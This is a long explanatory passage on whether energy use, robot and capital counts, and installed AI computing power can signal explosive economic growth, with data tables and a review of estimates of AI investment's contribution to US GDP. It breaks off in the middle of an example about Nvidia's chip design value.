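Early industrialisation in England and Wales pushed the elasticity above 1. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) reports that each kilowatt-hour supported about 21 cents of GDP before industrialisation and only 11 cents in its early phases. The figure later rose to about 13 cents. Italy industrialised later and had no such fall in this period.

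Contucci and colleagues attribute the fall to engineers building steam engines before anyone understood the physics. They think AI, which also lacks a settled theory, could have the same effect. That is a lot to infer from one country. A simpler explanation is that Britain relied heavily on coal, which is a low-quality fuel.

Elsewhere the record is mixed. *Energy and Economic Growth* (Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern, 2014) compiles energy data going back as far as 1800, though the early figures are uncertain because historians have to estimate how much wood and animal power people used. Energy use per person roughly quadrupled in Sweden and nearly tripled in the United States between the late nineteenth and late twentieth centuries. It has been roughly flat in both countries since the early 1970s, and in England and Wales it has fluctuated without a clear trend since 1913.

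In 1800, Americans used twice as much energy per person as Swedes. Spaniards and Italians have never used as much per person as Americans did then, although they are now many times richer than those Americans were.

The economic historians Kander, Malanima and Warde found that the energy intensity of today's rich countries fell during the twentieth century and that the differences between countries narrowed. Worldwide, energy use rose 2.8-fold between 1970 and 2019 while real GDP rose 4.5-fold, an elasticity of 0.68.

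### What 99 countries show

Csereklyei and colleagues compared 99 countries from 1971 to 2010. In any given year, a country with 1 percent more income per person used about 0.7 percent more energy per person, so its energy intensity was about 0.3 percent lower. The relationship hardly changed over the four decades.

Energy intensity fell fastest in countries where income grew fastest, and tended to rise slightly where income didn't grow at all. The worldwide decline therefore came mainly from countries getting richer, with little general improvement that reached every country regardless of growth. This matters for forecasts of explosive growth because efficiency gains that rise with income could make a large difference to energy use, while a fixed gain of 1 percent a year would make little difference in an economy growing by 30 percent a year.

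Estimates of the elasticity of energy use with respect to GDP depend on which fuels researchers count. Many studies leave out wood and farm waste, which poor countries burn in large amounts. Those countries then seem to use very little energy relative to GDP, and energy intensity seems to rise with income, at least at first. Converting incomes at market exchange rates, which ignore differences in living costs, changes the pattern again. All the difficulties of measuring GDP also affect the estimates.

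It is also unclear whether energy use drives growth or growth drives energy use. The ecologist James Brown and his colleagues found an elasticity of 0.76, close to the three-quarters power that relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass, and inferred that energy directly limits economic activity. A writer in Power Magazine objected that the correlation can't show the direction of causation. Csereklyei and colleagues cite a review of the statistical tests, which found few robust results except that income drives energy use once researchers account for energy prices. If that is right, energy use could still measure the size of an economy, but it would be a poor early signal of growth because it would follow growth.

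### Primary, final and useful energy

Most of these figures are for primary energy, which is energy in the form people first obtain it, such as coal or crude oil. Final energy is what reaches the customer, such as electricity or petrol. Useful energy is the motion, heat or light that the customer's equipment delivers.

Suppose a power station burns 100 units of coal and turns a third of it into electricity, which runs a motor that is 85 percent efficient. Primary energy is 100 units, final energy is 33 and useful energy is 28. If solar panels replace the power station, statisticians usually count only the 33 units of electricity as primary energy. Primary energy use falls by two-thirds, although the motor does the same work.

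Useful energy should follow output more closely, because it already includes the gains from better power stations and motors. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr argued that useful energy explains most of America's growth in the twentieth century when added to capital and labour in a standard growth model. *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2022) objects that such models have several adjustable parameters, which researchers fit to past data and allow to vary between periods. A model that fits the past for this reason may not predict the future.

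Useful energy is also hard to measure. Utilities meter electricity, but nobody meters the work done by every motor, boiler and lamp, so researchers multiply final energy by estimated efficiencies. In *Toward better understanding of energy in economics*, Hanley (2025) instead uses the energy available to firms, because figures for the useful part are unlikely to exist. Like any measure of inputs, useful energy doesn't capture improvements in what people do with it.

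### Decoupling, trade and rebound

Energy use per person has fallen in some rich countries while their economies grew. From 1971 to 2010, it fell by 0.24 percent a year in the United States and 0.35 percent a year in the United Kingdom. But Csereklyei and colleagues found too few such countries to change the overall pattern. In a 2020 review of more than 800 studies of decoupling, Helmut Haberl and colleagues also found that lasting absolute decoupling was rare. They concluded that primary energy had decoupled from GDP mainly to the extent that people had become better at converting primary energy into useful energy.

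National figures can exaggerate decoupling because they cover only energy used at home. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the steel from China, British energy use falls and Chinese energy use rises. Trade can't explain the fall in world energy intensity, though, because the world total includes the energy used in every country. Intensity across the 99 countries combined fell by about 1.1 percent a year. Research that Csereklyei and colleagues cite attributes more of the global decline to better technology within industries than to shifts between broad sectors.

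Efficiency gains save less energy than engineers expect because people respond by consuming more. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a new furnace halves the energy needed to make a tonne of glass. If glass gets cheaper and sales rise by half, energy use falls by 25 percent instead of 50, so the rebound is half of the expected saving. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded from a 2021 review that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of expected savings.

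In an economy of self-reproducing machines, the rebound could be much larger. Binder found that electricity generation was among the sectors that took longest to replace themselves. If energy limits growth, energy saved in one factory can be used to build the next, and total energy use might not fall at all.

### Energy and electricity growth in 2025 and 2026

World energy use grew by 1.3 percent in 2025, down from 2 percent in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. World GDP grew by 3.1 percent, so the elasticity of energy use with respect to GDP was about 0.42. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, fell by nearly 2 percent, in line with its average yearly fall in the 2010s but faster than the 1.3 percent a year between 2019 and 2024.

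Electricity use grew by about 3 percent, almost exactly as fast as GDP. This is partly because electricity is closer to useful energy, but also because people are switching from fuels to electricity, most visibly in cars, so electricity use can rise without any extra output. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity use but only a small part of the growth worldwide.

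The table shows energy growth in 2025 alongside the electricity forecasts in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

| | Energy use, 2025 | Electricity use, 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| United States | more than 2% | close to 2% |
| China | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| India | about 1% | 7% |

None of these rates is close to explosive, and several have little to do with the economy. Indian electricity use grew by only 1.6 percent in 2025 because an early monsoon reduced the need for cooling, which helps explain the jump forecast for 2026. American energy use rose at its second-fastest rate since 2000, excluding recoveries from recessions. The IEA attributes this partly to economic growth and data centres, but also to a harsh winter and power companies switching from gas to coal. Coal plants generally waste more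 heat than gas plants, so the switch raised primary energy use without producing more electricity.

### Garrett's constant

Timothy Garrett, an atmospheric scientist, thinks economists should compare energy use with W, the sum of the world's real GDP over every year in history, rather than with yearly GDP. Garrett and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2019, W rose 2.7-fold while yearly energy use, E, rose 2.8-fold. The ratio W/E stayed near 5.50 trillion dollars (at 2019 prices) for each exajoule used per year, give or take 0.21. Garrett thinks this is because civilisation needs energy to maintain everything it has built and learned, much as an adult body needs food to maintain tissue that grew in childhood.

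If the ratio is truly constant, then each year's output, which is the amount added to W, must be proportional to the increase in energy use:

Y = w × (yearly increase in E)

where Y is world GDP and w is the constant. An economy with constant GDP would still need more energy every year. If energy use stopped growing, real GDP would have to fall to zero, and Garrett and colleagues suggest that hyperinflation would bring this about.

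Recent data don't fit the formula. World GDP in 2019 was about $84 trillion, so the formula requires energy use to grow by about 15 exajoules a year, or 2.5 percent. Energy use grew by only 8 exajoules in 2025, and by an average of 1.4 percent a year over the preceding decade (Burger 2026, *Global energy demand up 1.3% in 2025, electricity demand up by 3%*). Garrett and colleagues warn that the formula doesn't hold from year to year, but a decade of growth at little more than half the required rate is stronger evidence against it. Their own figures for 2019, $3,547 trillion and 609 exajoules, already give a ratio of 5.82, above the stated range.

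An earlier forecast was also too low. In *Can we predict long-run economic growth?*, Garrett (2012) used the constant to predict that world GDP would grow by about 2.2 percent a year over the next decade or so. Ten years later, he and his colleagues put recent growth at close to 3 percent.

Hanley argues that the ratio could never have been constant, because it reflects the efficiency of hundreds of millions of firms that keep changing their products and machinery. He recalculated it and found that it rose after 1970 and was much higher in earlier centuries. He thinks Garrett's figures overstate energy use in those centuries. A few months earlier, in *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'* (2025), he had called the relationship probable for the years since 1970. Both papers are preprints.

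In the open review of that critique, Andrew Jarvis raised the further objection that W counts everything ever produced and never subtracts what has decayed. Garrett replied that the adjustment for inflation takes care of decay. This is unconvincing, because adjusting for inflation only expresses old output in today's dollars and doesn't subtract the value of a house that has burned down. Blair Fix expected the ratio to depend heavily on the choice of GDP data, and doubted that inflation is meaningful for centuries when most economic activity involved no money.

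The claim about zero growth has a more basic flaw. W rises by definition in every year that anyone produces anything. If energy use levelled off, W/E would start to rise, and nothing in the data suggests that output would instead fall to zero and keep the ratio constant.

The constant is probably a coincidence, since both quantities grew smoothly by about 2 percent a year for half a century. Even if it held, energy use would be a poor indicator of explosive growth. Ten years of growth at 30 percent a year would multiply yearly output almost 14-fold, but W would rise only 2.3-fold because it includes so much past output, and energy use would rise no faster than W.

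### What growth of 30 percent would require

The table shows how fast energy use would grow if world output grew by 30 percent a year with a constant population.

| Assumption | Growth of energy use per year | Energy use after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett's constant | 3%, rising to 16% | 2.3 times today's |
| Elasticity of 0.42, as in 2025 | 12% | 3 times |
| Elasticity of 0.7, as across 99 countries | 20% | 6 times |
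| Energy intensity falls by 2% a year | 27% | 11 times |
| Energy intensity stays constant | 30% | 14 times |

An elasticity of 0.7 is the best supported, which makes 20 percent a year a reasonable starting point. But that evidence comes from economies in which people spent more of their money on services as they got richer. An economy of robot factories would shift away from services. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction and machinery make up far more of output than they do today, and once every sector grows at the same rate with unchanging technology, energy use grows as fast as output. Replacing workers with machines also adds to energy use directly, because the machines need energy and the workers still eat, heat their homes and drive. During Britain's early industrialisation, energy use grew faster than output for decades as machines replaced muscle.

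Other effects would lower the elasticity. Much of the new output might be software, research or better medicine, which need little energy per dollar. Machines would also be newer on average. If the stock doubles every 2.6 years, at least half of it is less than 2.6 years old, so efficient designs spread quickly. More solar power would reduce measured primary energy without changing what the machines do. Energy use has also grown more slowly than capital in the past. From 1970 to 2019, the world's capital stock grew 7.9-fold while energy use grew 2.8-fold, although much of that capital is buildings, which use less power than robots would.

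An elasticity near 1 seems more plausible if factories and robots lead growth, and a low one seems more plausible if ideas and services do. In either case, except under Garrett's constant, energy use would soon grow at least nine times as fast as it did in 2025, which would be easy to notice. Estimating output growth from the energy figures would be much harder. Energy growth of 20 percent a year would mean output growth of 20 percent at an elasticity of 1, 30 percent at 0.7, and 54 percent at the 2025 elasticity of 0.42.

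## What counts of robots and physical capital show so far

Davidson, Hadshar and Binder think a fully automated economy could double its stock of machines in about a year. The best records for testing this cover industrial robots, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, has counted for three decades. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that moves along at least three axes. Most do narrow jobs, and of those installed in 2025, 59 percent handle materials or tend other machines and 16 percent weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock hits 5 million milestone*.

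### Industrial robots

Factories had about 5 million robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* gives more precise figures from the same edition, with almost 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed during the year. The federation's *World Robotics 2025 report* put the 2024 stock at 4,664,000, so the stock grew by 8.9 percent, a rate that would double it in about eight years. The stock more than doubled over the previous seven years, so its growth is not speeding up.

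Yearly installations rose by 11 percent in 2025, but in 2024 they had been 2 percent below the record set in 2022. Since 2022, they have grown by only about 3 percent a year. The stock of robots grew faster than that because factories were installing about three times as many robots as they retired. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would be growth of about 7.5 percent a year from 2025.

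China accounted for nearly all of the growth in robot installations in 2025. It installed 354,000 robots, 20 percent more than in 2024 and 59 percent of the world total. The rest of the world installed about 249,000, compared with 247,000 in 2024. American installations rose by 12 percent, but Japan's fell by 19 percent and the European Union's by 11 percent.

China's own statistics suggest much faster growth. *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, reports that the country made 773,074 industrial robots in 2025, up 28 percent. That is 170,000 more than the IFR says the whole world installed. Exports can't explain the gap, because the IFR would count exported robots in the countries that bought them. Some robots may still have been in warehouses, but the bureau probably also counts simpler machines that the IFR leaves out. *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*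 (王, 2026) reports that output then grew by 32.3 percent in the first ten months of 2026. At that rate, yearly output would double every two and a half years.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots matter more to the case for an industrial explosion, because a robot that can do any manual job could also help build more robots. The number of humanoids is growing extremely fast from a tiny base, but nobody knows exactly how many there are.

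The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) published its first count of humanoid robots in 2026 and found that firms sold about 7,000 worldwide in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a humanoid must look human and work autonomously in places designed for people, but it doesn't need legs. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries the IFR's press release, adds that the count covers only robots taller than 140 cm. The Chinese company Unitree said in its prospectus that it shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and had 32.4 percent of the world market, according to Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026). Those figures imply a world total of about 17,000. Height probably explains much of the difference between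 the two totals, since Unitree's best-selling G1 is only about 130 cm tall.

The counts for the first half of 2026 differ almost as much. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a figure from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* gives one from Counterpoint Research. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that a third firm, IDC, counted more than 19,000 from China and put them at 77.9 percent of the world total. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a much higher claim from a Chinese industry alliance.

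| Who counted | Period | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | about 7,000 |
| Unitree (implied) | 2025 | about 17,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 |
| IDC (implied) | First half of 2026 | about 24,400 |
| Chinese industry alliance | First half of 2026 | over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. The market leader, Agibot, sells some models on wheels, and Unitree says these aren't humanoids, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because the counts for Unitree also differ. Smart Analytics Global credits it with 5,900 robots, while Counterpoint credits it with more than 7,000.

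Every count shows very fast growth. Smart Analytics Global's total was 3.7 times its figure for the first half of 2025, so shipments were doubling about every six months. Some company figures show even faster growth but are less informative because they start from a small base. *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026) reports that UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, up 1,947 percent, so it had sold only about 45 a year earlier.

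Few of these robots work in factories. In Counterpoint's breakdown, entertainment accounts for 33.6 percent of shipments, research and the production of training data for 27 percent, guiding visitors for 19 percent, manufacturing for 12.8 percent and logistics for 4.9 percent. Smart Analytics Global says that over 70 percent went to "industrial and commercial" uses. Counterpoint's categories also come to 70 percent if everything except research and data production, including entertainment, counts as industrial or commercial. The IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant. The federation says that many applications still need a person to operate the robot remotely.

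Forecasters expect growth in humanoid robot shipments to slow. Smart Analytics Global predicts about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million in 2030, or growth of 70 percent a year. Bank of America predicts 90,000 and 1.2 million, or 91 percent a year. At either rate, humanoids would rival industrial robots in yearly numbers by about 2030.

### How statisticians add up capital

Robots are a small part of the capital stock, which also includes buildings, lorries, machine tools and software. Statisticians can't count all of these, so they estimate the stock from records of past spending. This is the perpetual inventory method, and its basic formula is

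Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Kₜ + Iₜ

where K is the stock, I is real investment during the year and δ is the fraction of the stock that wears out. Neither I nor δ is easy to observe.

Measured real investment depends on the deflator. If spending on a type of equipment rises by 10 percent a year and statisticians estimate that its quality-adjusted price falls by 5 percent a year, real investment grows by 16 percent a year. If they estimate that the price falls by 20 percent a year, real investment grows by 38 percent, and the stock of equipment eventually grows at the same rate. The choice of deflator can therefore put measured growth well below or well above the explosive threshold for the same spending.

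The value of δ depends on how long the equipment lasts, which statisticians often have to assume. If investment grows at a steady rate g, the stock settles at I/(g + δ). With investment of $100 growing at 3 percent a year, the stock is $1,250 if 5 percent wears out each year and $769 if 10 percent does. Both stocks grow at 3 percent, so a wrong assumption about service life distorts the size of the stock much more than its growth. If service lives change, though, the error in growth can also be large. Binder expects an automated economy to build flimsier machines, and statisticians who kept using the old service lives would overstate its capital.

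The IFR's robot stock is also a perpetual inventory, measured in units instead of dollars. The federation assumes that a robot retires after 12 years. Adding 2025 installations to the stock at the end of 2024 and subtracting the stock at the end of 2025 gives about 187,000 retirements, close to the roughly 178,000 robots that firms installed in 2013. If robots last 15 years instead, the stock is roughly half a million robots larger, but it still grew by about 9 percent.

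A more basic problem is that different kinds of machines may not add up to a meaningful total. In 1953 the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson asked what unit economists used to measure the "capital" in their growth models. If they used money, the total depended on the interest rate. Robinson objected that this made it circular to explain the interest rate by the quantity of capital, as economists had wanted to do. For example, a machine that earns $100 a year for ten years is worth $772 to an investor when the interest rate is 5 percent and $309 when it is 30 percent. Explosive growth might well push interest rates that high, so the value of existing machines could fall by more than half even if they all still worked.

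Valuing machines at what they cost to make doesn't fully solve the problem, because production takes time and the cost includes interest. Paul Samuelson, who had been on the other side of the dispute, gave a famous example in 1966. One way of making a product takes 7 units of labour two years before it is ready. Another takes 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. With a wage of 1 and an interest rate of r, the costs are

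7(1 + r)² and 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

The first method is cheaper at interest rates below 50 percent, the second between 50 and 100 percent, and the first again above 100 percent, so one cannot say which method uses more capital without knowing the interest rate. Samuelson conceded the point. Such reversals seem to be rare in practice, so most economists went on adding up capital by its value in money. National accounts also add it up this way.

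### Tonnes of buildings, roads and machines

Measuring capital by mass requires neither interest rates nor price indices. In *Global socioeconomic material stocks rise 23-fold over the 20th century*, Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues (2017) estimated the mass of the materials in use in the world's buildings, infrastructure and machinery. They added up the materials that went into these stocks each year and removed them after an assumed lifetime. This is another perpetual inventory, with service lives but no deflators. The total reached 792 billion tonnes in 2010, 23 times its level in 1900, having grown 2.9 percent a year and doubled every 24 years on average. World GDP grew by a broadly similar factor. In a 2018 update, some of the same researchers put the stock at 961 billion tonnes in 2015. If the two estimates are comparable, growth rose to 3.9 percent a year between 2010 and 2015, a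 doubling time of 18 years.

Emily Elhacham and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, compared this total with the dry weight of all living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Human-made mass was about 3 percent of living biomass in 1900 and overtook it around 2020, give or take six years. It was doubling roughly every 20 years. The study took its figures for human-made mass largely from the work of Krausmann's group, so it is not an independent check.

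Most of this mass is concrete, sand, gravel and brick, and metals make up only a few percent. Tonnage is therefore a reasonable measure of how much people have built, but machines hardly affect it. If industrial robots weighed a tonne each on average, all 5 million would weigh as much as the steel China makes in two days.

### Where the counts disagree

The table puts the measures in order of speed. The growth rate for capital in money follows from Garrett and colleagues' figures.

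| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of material stocks | 1900–2010 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Mass of material stocks | 2010–2015 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| World capital stock in money | 1970–2019 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 2025 | 8.9% | 8 years |
| Industrial robots installed | 2025 | 11% | 6.5 years |
| Industrial robots made in China | January–October 2026 | 32% | 2.5 years |
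| Humanoid robots shipped | First half of 2026 | about 275% | 6 months |

The first four rows are stocks and the last three are yearly or half-yearly flows, which can change much faster. Humanoids are at the bottom mainly because there were hardly any in 2024, and concrete is near the top because people have been pouring it for over a century.

Capital measured in money has grown somewhat faster than capital measured by mass, probably because the money measure includes software and better design. A new control program can make a robot far more useful without adding mass, and a computer chip worth thousands of dollars weighs almost nothing. Investment measured in money should reflect these improvements if buyers pay for them and the price index is accurate.

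A robot count treats an arm that lifts car bodies the same as a small arm that packs chocolates. The choice of category matters even more. China reported making 18.6 million "service robots" in 2025, 24 times as many as industrial ones. Most of these must be household machines such as vacuum cleaners, so a total of all robots would mainly count household machines. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses the robot stock to indicate how much physical work machines can do, but cautions that industrial robots are not autonomous agents.

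In China in 2026, robot output grew quickly while total investment fell, so either measure alone would give a misleading picture of the economy. Output of industrial robots rose by 32 percent in the first ten months, and value added in equipment manufacturing, the sector that makes them, rose by 10 percent. Over the same months, investment in fixed assets fell by 8.1 percent and manufacturing investment by 2.9 percent, according to WAM's *Chinese economy maintains stable growth in October* (2026). Much of the fall came from property development, which was down 21.6 percent. Investment in intellectual property rose by 9.2 percent.

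None of the large stocks is close to doubling in a year. To double the number of industrial robots in 2026, factories would have to install more than 5 million, about eight times what the IFR expects. To double human-made mass in a year, people would have to add over a trillion tonnes, compared with roughly 30 billion tonnes a year around 2020. Doubling human-made mass is somewhat too strict a test of growth in machines, because robot factories could multiply without the number of houses and roads doubling. They would still need metal, and in Binder's model metal output doubles within months. China makes about half of the world's steel, and its output fell by 4.4 percent in 2025.

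## Installed computing power and why it barely appears in GDP

The number of AI chips is growing much faster than the number of factory robots or buildings. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Yet American GDP grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The chips add little to GDP because computing is still a small share of all spending, most of the hardware is imported, and the national accounts seem to omit part of what American chip designers earn.

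### Chips, operations, watts and tokens

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch estimates them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. A plain count of chips would be misleading because newer ones do more work. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the AI chips it makes with Google, but their combined computing power doubled, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports. Epoch therefore converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents:

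H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip / peak operations per second of an H100)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion simple (8-bit) operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can together perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second.

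Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, according to its documentation. If the same range applied to the world total, an estimate of 20 million would have an interval of about 13 to 30 million. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error that is the same percentage every year cancels out.

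The total also includes chips that aren't running yet. Epoch assumes that installation takes about three months, which leaves about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this hardly matters while sales grow 2.5-fold a year, because chips more than three years old are then only about 6 percent of all those ever sold. If sales levelled off, retirements would matter much more, and a total that ignored them could never fall.

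H100-equivalents measure what chips could do at full speed, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. They also leave out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast an AI model can produce output. Epoch built a second index that includes both. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Electrical power is easier to check, because a data centre's power supply is hard to hide. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the maximum power each can draw, and the whole site typically uses about twice that. But power capacity doesn't reflect improvements in the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's power capacity rose nearly tenfold in two years, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW, while its computing power rose more than 16-fold, from 103,000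 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, come closest to a measure of output. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for them appears to be growing much faster than supply. But a token count gives idle chat the same weight as working software, and it rises when a model reasons at length to reach the same answer. None of these units accounts for improvements in software. According to Epoch AI, the cost of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Converting such gains into a quantity of output requires a quality-adjusted price index.

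Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses building permits and satellite images to track 86 sites, which have an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. In its data, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten months. The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent as much computing power as Colossus 2.

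Electricity use at all data centres has grown much more slowly. The IEA estimated in 2025 that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and that their use had grown 12 percent a year over five years. It expected use to reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, growing about 15 percent a year. Most of these data centres stored files and ran websites long before the AI boom, so growth in the total understates growth at AI data centres.

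| Measure | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2025 | 4.4-fold | 6 months |
| Computing power of the largest site | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| OpenAI's electrical power, 2025 | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Electrical power of the largest site | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
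| Electricity used by all data centres, 2019–2024 | 12% | 6 years |

Quarterly sales grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Gross domestic intelligence

According to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, Morgan Stanley analysts have suggested that investors may start to compare countries by "gross domestic intelligence", which would rank them by their AI resources, above all chips, networking gear and data centres. Moneywise adds specialised expertise to the list. Nobody publishes an official version, but Epoch's estimates give an idea of the result. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about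 10 percent to China. Chinese figures may be too low, because Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on China's computing clusters as a lower bound.

The ranking depends on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Euro.cz, while OpenAI rents its computing power and would score close to zero on ownership. A country can rank high by location because it has cheap electricity, even if the AI there serves customers elsewhere.

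Like energy use, computing capacity is an input, so a country that doubled it and left half of it idle would double its score without producing more. David Havrlant, an economist at the bank ING, told Euro.cz that GDP had measured textile mills, then car factories and now computing, but that in ten years analysts might prefer to count farms for artificial brain tissue. Computing capacity could still be useful for judging who can train and run large AI systems, though it indicates little about the size of an economy.

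### Why imported chips don't add to GDP

One way to calculate GDP is to add up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $50,000 server from Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $50,000, so GDP doesn't change. Subtracting the import only removes foreign production that the investment figure had included. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* gives the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. GDP mostly records the $500 difference.

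Equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and most of it is imported. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy accounting study, found that American imports of servers in the first nine months of 2025 were almost double those of a year earlier. Most of these servers came from Mexico and Vietnam.

Computing power barely appears in world GDP mainly because spending on it is a small share of the total. The economist Jason Furman puts American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them at about $840 billion a year. If that is 72 percent of the world total, the world spends about $1.2 trillion, very roughly 1 percent of its GDP. Imports explain little at the world level, because one country's imports are another's exports.

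### From 92 percent of growth to almost nothing

In 2025 several economists said that AI was driving most American growth. Furman calculated that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of the year (Fortune, 2025). These two categories made up 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of its growth.

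The calculation did not subtract imports, and it included software unrelated to AI. The result was also higher because total growth was low early in the year, after companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs. If the economy had grown twice as fast, the same investment would have accounted for 46 percent of growth.

When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution after subtracting imports was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that it averaged around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed much more, including 2.4 points in the third quarter.

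Other estimates were lower still. Joseph Briggs and his colleagues at Goldman Sachs said in early 2026 that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025, and the analyst Joseph Politano put its contribution at 0.2 of the 2.2 percentage points of growth. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had estimated that it accounted for 39 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025. She stood by the calculation but described it as probably a maximum. The Spokesman-Review lists Morgan Stanley economists among those whose estimates were as low as zero, while another Morgan Stanley team, quoted by Fortune (2026), attributed 25 percent of 2025 growth to data-centre investment.

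| Published | Who | Imports subtracted | Contribution of AI or technology investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Furman | No | 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Yes | About 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 |
| Early 2026 | Politano | Yes | 0.2 points in 2025 |
| Early 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Yes | "Basically zero" in 2025 |
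| July 2026 | Federal Reserve economists | No | 0.75 points |
| July 2026 | The same economists | Yes | 0.14 points |

The last two rows come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). They illustrate the problem most clearly because the same people measured the same spending before and after subtracting imports, and the second figure was four-fifths lower.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, has since estimated that the data-centre boom raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom. Investment above its 2015–2022 trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and he assumed that 75 percent of it came from abroad, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP in domestic production. In the simulation, builders and engineers then spend their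 wages, but the central bank raises interest rates in response, which holds back housing and other investment and roughly offsets that spending.

This addition to the level of GDP built up over more than two years, so it added less than 0.15 points a year to growth, close to the Federal Reserve economists' figure. Adding the boom in AI shares, which makes people feel richer and spend more, raises the total effect to 0.6 percent. Furman left out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are beginning but still debatable.

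### The missing value of Nvidia's designs

Subtracting imports is correct only if the accounts also record what Americans contributed to those imports. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that they don't. Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it designs chips but owns no factories. In Epoch's simplified example, Nvidia pays companies such as TSMC in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip, then sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker sells it to an American data centre for $50,000.

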